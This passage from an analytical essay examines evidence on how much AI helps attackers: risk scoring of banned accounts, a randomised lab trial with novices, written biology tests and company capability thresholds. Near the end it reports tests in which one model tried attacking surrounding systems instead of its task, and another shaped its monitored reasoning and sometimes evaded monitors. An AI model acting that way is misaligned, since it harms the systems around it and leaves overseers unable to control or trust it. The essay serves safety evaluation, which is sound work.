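| Few attackers get that far | Number of accounts with access to a victim's network | Heavy use of AI within a small group |
| The activity went undetected | A random sample of accounts that Anthropic had not banned, and other AI companies' records | Lateral movement is more common there |

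It would help most to know how many accounts had access to a victim's network, and Anthropic could probably estimate this from its existing records. If only 60 of the 832 had access, 90% of those used AI for lateral movement. If 500 had access, only 11% did, and it would make sense to ask whether the model was failing, refusing or not needed.

High use is also hard to interpret. Asking a model for malware takes little effort, so many people may do it even if the result is no better than what they could find elsewhere. To find out whether malware development had been holding them back, researchers would need to know how many could have obtained malware without the model.

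### The risk score

Anthropic also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which it calls the AI Risk Enablement Score. Guru and colleagues describe three components:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the person's intent is, how skilled they are, what threat intelligence suggests about them, and how they try to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is. Tools that let the model act by itself get the most points.
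- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. No other activity predicted a high score as well. Some of that difference probably comes from how the score works. A person operating inside a victim's network usually has clear intent and could do serious damage, and both earn points. The higher average is therefore not independent evidence that these attackers were more dangerous.

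The researchers did check for a similar overlap with technical skill. When they removed skill from the score, the ranking of accounts hardly changed, and skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the remaining points. They concluded that an attacker's skill is now a poor guide to how much AI helps them. But Claude had graded skill from people's prompts and use of tools. Skill is hard to judge when the AI does the technical work, and grading errors would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot.

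The number of techniques was a poor guide too. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled people used about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Anthropic attributes the difference to GTG-1002 having the AI link the stages of an attack, which ATT&CK had no category for.

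### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues suggest that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier to carry out, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

They also say the growth was concentrated among people using AI for the most harmful activities, including lateral movement. But lateral movement can't account for much of the growth. If each half of the year had the same number of accounts, a rise of 22.6 percentage points means about 94 more accounts at medium risk or above, and only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement all year.

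Users' requests changed much less than their scores. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves. The use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. Even a small rise in scores can move many accounts across a cutoff. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), a rise of only about 6 points in the average would produce the whole jump. A shift from the chat interface to Claude Code could account for some of that rise, because the choice of interface itself affects the score.

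Nearly all the accounts above the cutoff were probably medium risk. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the security blogger jcmunera (2026) reports that Verizon's version of the data covered 793 people over 11 months, and that less than 1% of them were rated high or critical. The typical change was therefore from low to medium.

Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. CGTN (2026) notes that Verizon warned this finding might already be out of date, and that the data did not cover Mythos. The operations Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026 used AI in many later stages of attacks, but we can't tell from selected cases whether the 6.5% figure has risen.

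### Adding or multiplying

Anthropic adds the three components of its score, although traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Multiplying follows the logic of an attack chain, in which one missing ingredient means failure. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which accounts and techniques deserve defenders' attention. They give the example of someone with clearly malicious intent and working malware but no known victim. Multiplying the components would give this person a score of zero, as it would a beginner who meant no harm but accidentally produced a dangerous program.

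In this invented comparison, the product is the result of dividing each component by its maximum, multiplying those shares together, and putting the answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Account | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working malware, no known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
| Dangerous program made by accident | 0 | 30 | 24 | 54 | 0 |
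| Moderate in every respect | 18 | 18 | 15 | 51 | 13 |

The moderate account ranks last by sum and first by product. The sum is more useful to an investigator deciding whom to look at, because a zero for impact often means only that nobody has found a victim yet. An early warning should come before a victim is found.

Adding risk scores can send resources to places where nothing will happen. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, criticised the US Department of Homeland Security for rating possible terrorist targets this way. The department gave up to 80 points for a target's vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added them. A target that nobody was going to attack could score 80 and rank above one that scored 50 for vulnerability and consequences and 20 for likelihood. Officials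 knew they could multiply instead. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology* (2007) records that the department's official formula changed from a sum to a product for the 2006 budget year.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that multiplying these factors can also misdirect resources. This can happen when the factors are correlated. Suppose one target is equally likely to have a 20% chance of an attack that would cost $100 million, or no chance of an attack and nothing to lose. The averages are 10% and $50 million, which multiply to $5 million, but the true expected loss is $10 million. A second target with a steady 10% chance of losing $80 million has an expected loss of $8 million. Multiplying averages therefore wrongly ranks the second target as the greater risk.

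A sum is especially bad for finding a bottleneck, because five extra points raise the total by five wherever they are added. Guru and colleagues accept that their scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so we can't use the rise from 33% to 56% to estimate how many more attacks to expect. To forecast that, Anthropic would have to replace the points with estimated probabilities, using a small probability instead of zero where it had no evidence, and multiply them. It could still use the sum to decide which accounts to investigate first.

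## Laboratory trials with novices

Anthropic's records of banned accounts show what people asked Claude to do, but not how they would have managed without it. A randomised trial can measure the difference AI makes. In the largest such trial on hazardous laboratory skills, the research non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of the time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI did not increase the share of people who completed the core work, though it probably helped them get further before they stopped.

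### How the trial worked

Participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. They had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which used low-risk materials to represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they could try each one as often as they liked.

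An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups at random. If participants had chosen their own group, the most motivated or experienced people might have chosen AI, and that could have explained any advantage. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, so a large gap in the results is probably due to AI.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the scientists judging their work did not. Two coordinators who took no part in the judging collected the samples and mixed those from both groups. This blinding prevents the judges from being more generous to one group, even unintentionally, but participants who know their group may still try harder or give up sooner because of it.

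The researchers also pre-registered the trial, recording its design before the work began. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. With five tasks, 22 monitored steps and several measures of speed, some difference was likely to appear by chance, and researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can pick that one. Hong and colleagues registered their detailed statistical plan only after the trial had started, and they lowered the pass mark for one task after it had ended. They did both before they knew who was in which group, so they couldn't have known which group these decisions would favour.

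Secret use of AI in the internet group, which served as the comparison, seems to have been rare, though it is a known problem in such trials. The laboratory's network blocked AI services for this group, and only 4 of its 76 members reported using AI occasionally. Excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The P-value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no sign that AI raised the completion rate, though the P-value does not measure the probability that AI is useless.

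Only nine people finished, so the result is very imprecise. If two more people with AI had completed the sequence, the success rate would have been 7.8% with AI and 6.6% without it. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore about as consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of success by three quarters as with AI more than doubling them.

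Hong and colleagues expected more participants to finish. They assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and planned for about 75 people per group to give the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. In a separate survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% without AI and 27% with it. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the completion rate to about 12%.

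The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, and the trial all but rules that out for these participants and models. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is still inside the confidence interval. Both predictions come from the same two forecast success rates, with and without AI, but the trial tests the first more strongly because the actual success rate without AI was so low.

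### What the intermediate steps add

Under the main outcome, someone who gave up in the first week and someone who failed at the last step count equally as failures. Recording how far each person got uses information from all 153 participants instead of mostly from nine.

Locating the bottleneck also helps, as it does on a cyber range. In an invented example, five people finish in each of two groups of 100, but 20 people reach the last step in the first group and 60 do in the second. The completion rates are identical, but the last step stops 75% of those who reach it in the first group and 92% in the second. If the second group had AI, it would have helped with the earlier steps but not with the last one, which matters most.

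Something like this may have happened in the trial. At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people got through with AI than without it. The exception was finishing one of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues then modelled how likely people were to reach a later step, and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped. These are probabilities that AI gave any benefit at all, and the benefit could be small. The 21 steps are also weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, so an early lead can carry through a whole task.

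The results for whole tasks, which Active Site gives in its summary for general readers, show where most people stopped.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 6.6% | 5.2% |

AI helped most clearly with the task that was already the easiest. People with AI completed it about six days sooner on average, and more of them succeeded, though the difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). The difference became significant (P = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding people after random assignment can make the groups unequal again. Even if everyone had succeeded at this task, most people would still have failed at least one of the other two.

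Multiplying the three rates predicts that 1.2% of the internet group and 2.0% of the AI group would finish everything. The actual figures were several times higher, because the same people tended to succeed at each task and because participants had to pass one core task before attempting another. The AI group's actual completion rate was also slightly lower than the internet group's, rather than higher as predicted.

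To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the range that has a 95% probability of containing the true value, under the model) from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result deserves less weight than the pre-registered one. The estimate is still the best available for a single task, and it suggests a modest benefit.

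### Tests on paper and on screen

Novices gain far more from AI when the task stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

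On three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible, novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, and more time might have changed the result. Ten people without a science background did most of the written and multiple-choice work, which is a small sample to generalise from, even if each person answered many questions.

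AI models working alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On one problem set, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Zhang and colleagues often compared the best model with the average participant, who didn't necessarily use that model, so part of the gap comes from that choice of comparison. But participants still seem to have lost some of the benefit the models could have given them. Most participants (83%) tried to check the AI's answers, and those who deferred to it more tended to do better. Their checks missed many errors, since participants with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

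Anthropic has tested people with more training. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete plan for a demanding virology procedure. Expert graders checked 18 points where a mistake would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical failures (of 18) |
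|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a group of six with only the internet, but nobody produced a complete plan, and even the best plan had two critical failures. The groups were small and the Opus 4.5 group worked under slightly different conditions, so the order of the two older models means little. The biologists did not measurably improve on what Mythos Preview did alone.

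A plan must get all 18 points right to be free of critical failures. The plans averaged 4.3 failures, which means they got about 76% of the points right. If every point were independent and had that same 76% chance, only 0.7% of plans would have no critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable at an average below 1.8 failures, or more than 90% of points right. Under the same assumptions, about 15% of plans would have no critical failures at that threshold.

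In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams planned biological attacks on paper, with or without an AI model, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's and often refused to help.

### Why the laboratory results were weaker

Tacit knowledge is the most familiar explanation. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing repeatedly under supervision. An essay from the University of Cambridge calls the move into the physical world "a significant pinch point" in weapons development. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found a similar divide among professional scientists,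 who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The trial only partly supports this explanation. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to struggle with the core task that turned out to be easiest, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group managed it without one, and AI seemed to help most on this task. If tacit knowledge were the whole explanation, AI should have helped least there.

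In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published evidence that the AI models had been part of the problem (the lead author is not the Rodriguez of the DeepMind study). Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks. It focused on a core task in which participants first made decisions at a computer and then did the work by hand. Hong and colleagues had counted the computer part as correct if the right choice was among those a participant requested, whereas the new analysis counted what each participant went on to use.

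| | Got the computer part right | Of those, succeeded by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 56 of 60 (93%) | 12 of 56 (21%) |
| Rodriguez, Mak and Admans | 29 of 60 (48%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |

The manual work is clearly the bottleneck in the first count. In the second, the two parts stop people about equally often, and an AI could in principle do one of them alone. The two rows differ because someone measured the earlier step more carefully in the second, not because anything about the participants changed.

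If everyone in the AI group who started the task had got the computer part right, and 41% of them had then succeeded, 25 people would have completed it instead of 12. That would be 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. The figures cover only the AI group, so they don't show how much of the internet group's failure happened at the computer. Still, they weaken the argument that manual skill puts a fixed limit on how much AI can help.

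Users' skill is a third possible cause. Benchmark questions are usually written by experts, who know the right terms and include the relevant facts. A novice may ask a vague question, fail to notice a wrong answer, and not know what to ask next. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the 2025 models handled poorly written questions much worse than the 2026 models. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before the trial, but their use varied from almost none to 1.4 million tokens.

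The heaviest AI users were no more successful than the others at the one task with enough successes to compare them. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between using AI more and doing better. But people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. Over the eight weeks, participants who had the AI came to think it was helping less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

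The number of steps doesn't explain the gap between the trial and the written tests. A long sequence lowers everyone's completion rate, but an advantage at each step should compound. If AI made success at each of three tasks 1.2 times as likely among people who had passed the previous one, it would make finishing all three about 1.7 times as likely. The low completion rate explains why the trial could miss a benefit of that size, but not why written tests show a much larger one.

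The comparison is also limited because the studies used different people, tasks and measures of success. Measuring the gap directly would require a trial in which the same novices, using the same model, answer written questions and then do the corresponding manual work.

### Whether experts matter more

Some critics of the trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so a better model should help them first, and a trial of novices would give a late warning. Past attackers were also often trained. Members with graduate degrees led the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme, and American investigators concluded that a government biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

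The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, whatever their training. In a country of 300 million people with 200,000 biology PhDs, that would be 300 people overall but an average of only 0.2 among the PhDs. An expert attacker would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk. The gap could be that large, because a novice's chance of success may be close to zero. The trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials, so its completion rate of about 6% is much higher than a novice working alone could expect.

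Expert attackers would probably also have a different bottleneck. They may have the manual skill but lack knowledge of a neighbouring field, which a model can supply in writing. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that it might only seem this way because people can't spot errors outside their own field.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a September 2026 test in which five teams spent 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an engineered plant disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, three had biologists from other fields, and every team had someone skilled at using AI. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.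 Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

With only five teams, and none working without AI, this evidence is suggestive at best. It fits the idea that AI can replace much of a specialist's knowledge in planning, at least for people who are already scientists and have help using the model. The specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical problems that the model hadn't mentioned. Testers in Anthropic's other exercises also observed that people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. For the non-specialists, checking had become a bigger obstacle than finding information.

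None of these exercises included laboratory work. As of mid-2026, no public trial appeared to have measured how much AI helps experts with laboratory work, the comparison most needed in this dispute.

### Newer models and slower trials

The trial's participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and they think a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is reasonable, but better advice may also help more people reach the manual work without helping them complete it.

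Tests without human participants suggest that even recent models have weaknesses in everyday laboratory reasoning. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from the records of drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it, so a person who knows what to ask may get much more from them than these scores suggest. The company Gamow Labs built the benchmark and graded the agents against what each laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the only good choice.

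OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) suggests one reason why older tests may have overstated what models can do. Many of those tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations. OpenAI's 100 tasks use raw experimental data, which is closer to what a person at the bench would show the model, but they still test the model without a human user.

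Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, drew five lessons from it in an essay for METR, which tests the abilities of AI models. The first is about timing. Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four leading models came out while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests companies use for each release are reliable. He admits this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model itself.

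Staffing the trial was a bigger obstacle than paying for it. The trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work and cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for one leading set of written biology questions. He encourages others to fund and join Active Site, so he has an interest in more trials, but the costs and timing he reports don't depend on that interest.

Righetti also expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, since experts are difficult to recruit and success is difficult to define when the work is new. He therefore wants researchers to start piloting them now. His fourth lesson is that a trial can underestimate a model, because people may need months to learn to use it well and others may later build better tools around it. Hong and colleagues similarly warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could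 enable.

His last lesson is that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. The filters that block dangerous biology requests probably took months to develop. If a company started work on its filters only after a year-long trial had found a large benefit to novices, people could have been using the model without them for well over a year.

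## How company thresholds describe the human role

Companies release new models far more often than researchers can run laboratory trials, so they need a quicker way to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Many developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have committed to adding them. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in 2025. Some thresholds depend on how much a model helps a person, and others on whether it removes a bottleneck, whether it can act without a person, or how much harm it would add.

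### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

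OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It lists two ways a model could do this: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. OpenAI introduces both with the word "including", so it is unclear whether anything else counts. A model might let one skilled attacker do the work of five but still need that person at every stage. It would remove a bottleneck, the shortage of skilled people, without automating either task. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar criticism, that AI could massively boost people before it automates their work.

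The wording also doesn't specify who the attacker is. A novice and an expert have different bottlenecks, so a model could remove one person's bottleneck but not the other's, and evaluators would have to decide which case matters.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems and develop working exploits for them "without human intervention". It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. In the second case, a person still chooses the goal, as GTG-1002's operators chose their targets. Both criteria concern what the model can do, so its rating doesn't drop if attackers choose to keep human approvals.

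The biological thresholds are more specific about people. A High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model either enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to the right equipment, can complete the whole production process without a person.

OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline keeps gradual increases from going unnoticed. Suppose four successive models each raise novices' success rate by 3 percentage points, taking it from 2% to 14% (the numbers are invented). A company that compared each model only with the previous one, and acted only on gains of at least 5 points, would never act. However, researchers can no longer recruit a comparison group that has only the tools of 2021. The internet group in Active Site's trial used the internet of 2025, so even a precise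 result would not have exactly matched OpenAI's measure.

### Google, Anthropic and Meta

A model crosses Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold for cyberattacks if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore be High at OpenAI without crossing Google's threshold, for example if it automated attacks that rarely do much damage. A model could also cross Google's threshold without being High at OpenAI. If it helped thousands of criminals write more convincing messages, it could add a lot of harm without automating a whole attack.

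Expected harm also depends on who can use the model, which doesn't affect the result of a test of ability. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by a factor that is 1 for a model anyone can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify. If public access would add $40 billion of harm a year, restricting access with a factor of 0.1 would reduce that to $4 billion a year.

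Anthropic's biological thresholds depend on whom the model helps. One covers significant help for people with a basic technical background, and a higher one covers help for better-resourced teams. Anthropic had no equivalent for cyberattacks. In an earlier version of its policy, it listed the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks as a possible danger, but had not decided on a threshold or safeguards. Anthropic dropped the category in the February 2026 version, although it still tests its models for cyber abilities.

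The thresholds in Meta's 2025 framework depend on whether a model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, a route to catastrophe that the company has identified in advance. Read literally, this means a model would not qualify if a competitor's model already enabled the same scenario. OpenAI's related rule for choosing which dangers to track leaves frontier AI out of the comparison, so a competitor's model makes no difference there. However, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the other company, and judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase.

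| Threshold | What crosses it | Person in the test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | Not specified |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Developing exploits alone, or new attacks from a high-level goal | None, or someone who sets the goal |
| OpenAI High, biology | Meaningful help with a known threat | Novice |
| OpenAI Critical, biology | Help with a new threat, or completing the whole process | Expert, or none |
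| Google, cyber | Enough help to add severe expected harm | Any attacker |
| Anthropic, biology | Significant help with weapons | Person with basic training, or a better-resourced team |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – |
| Meta | Uniquely enabling a threat scenario | Whoever the scenario describes |

These policies change often. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared Google's September 2025 policy with Anthropic's from February 2026. OpenAI announced a revision in August, but its *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, still assesses models against the High and Critical levels.

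### Two models in April 2026

OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating had been rising with its models' test scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could be High in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High. In April it released GPT-5.5 with the safeguards it requires at that level.

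Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the same month. The model did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, and a newer version did better. OpenAI would very probably have rated Mythos Preview High, because it could find flaws and develop exploits for them with little human help. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it still gave access only to the organisations in Project Glasswing.

Anthropic, the company without a cyber threshold, therefore imposed the tighter restriction. Someone who had read only the two policies would probably have predicted the opposite. But Anthropic acted voluntarily, and could have released Mythos Preview to everyone without violating a published cyber threshold. A threshold is useful mainly because outsiders know in advance what a company has promised and can object if it breaks that promise.

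### The first Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for a model it was still developing, later released as GPT-6 Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company paused internal work with the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and testing. The company could therefore protect the model without first having to prove it was dangerous.

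The company confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might have reflected flaws it had seen in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it developed working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

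These results mainly concern the first route to Critical, in which the model develops exploits on its own. They are strong evidence of ability, but they cover two hardened products, while the threshold specifies "many" critical systems. The framework also requires the model to work without human intervention, whereas OpenAI's announcement says Astra can work without a person guiding each step. A model that needed occasional help would fit the announcement's description but not the framework's. A count of how often the experts stepped in would show how much this difference matters.

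AISI's results on Zero Energy are closer to the second route, carrying out a whole attack. AISI thought these results supported the Critical rating for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, development slowed but didn't stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, prompted partly by the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and continued with smaller ones. It estimates that the work covered by the new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power.

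This may have complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, because the company was specifying them as it went. Outsiders can't easily judge, since the 2025 document does not define the Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but was still rewriting it when it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, describes another framework still in preparation, which covers the safety documents that OpenAI thinks should precede major training runs.

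OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. For other users, the safeguards are the model's own refusals, automated filters and account monitoring. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that these measures "sufficiently" minimised the risk, but the framework does not define "sufficiently" numerically.

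A model that can attack without human help might do so unasked. OpenAI simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face intrusion and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also monitors Astra in use and can pause it if it seems to be exceeding its instructions. Users of ChatGPT or OpenAI's coding tool may then have to review the action before the model continues.

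The review brings back a step that needs human approval. It can stop a model that misunderstands its user, but not an attacker, who would approve the action. The monitoring has limits too. OpenAI found that Astra had more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over the written reasoning that monitors read, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

### When help counts as meaningful

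OpenAI first runs automated tests and sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, including laboratory trials. The group makes a recommendation based on all the evidence, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, and they treat its score as a minimum because attackers may later find better ways to use the model.

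OpenAI can also treat a model as High without establishing that it is. It did so for the GPT-5.6 models in cybersecurity and biology. It had rated ChatGPT Agent High for biology in July 2025, while Active Site's trial was still running. If the company had waited for that trial's inconclusive result, the model would have had no extra safeguards in the meantime.

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) at Amazon and the company Nemesys Insights try to make the decision more exact for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They argue that a study should fix in advance who counts as a non-expert, which attacks and stages it covers, and what comparison would show "material" uplift. For biology, a non-expert must have completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a degree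 in the field. Every scenario must be capable of causing at least 100 casualties.

They tested a model before its release by having non-experts write attack plans, which specialists then graded without knowing who had used the model.

| Group | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Plan using a search engine | Revise the plan with the model |
| Control | Plan using a search engine | – |
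| Treatment | Plan with the model | – |

Comparing the treatment group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans measures how much the model helps someone start from nothing, while comparing the crossover group's two versions measures how much it helps improve an existing plan. The specialists graded each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, then judged the plan as a whole.

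Some plans written with the model's help contained expert-level instructions for several kinds of weapon, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A company that asked only whether the model could produce expert-level instructions would therefore have flagged more kinds of weapon than one that compared people working with and without the model.

Nobody revised a plan without the model, so the comparison between the two days can't separate the model's effect from the effect of an extra day's work. Suppose the average score rises from 40 to 50 on the second day. If another day with a search engine would have raised it to 48, the model accounts for only 2 of the 10 points. The comparison on the first day avoids this problem. Neither comparison can show whether a plan would work, because the chances of success are only the specialists' estimates.

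Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and large enough to matter. Significance depends heavily on the size of the study. With 10,000 people in each group, a rise in success from 10% to 11% would be significant, but with 20 in each, a rise from 10% to 30% would not be. A company that relied only on significance could react to a trivial effect and ignore a serious one.

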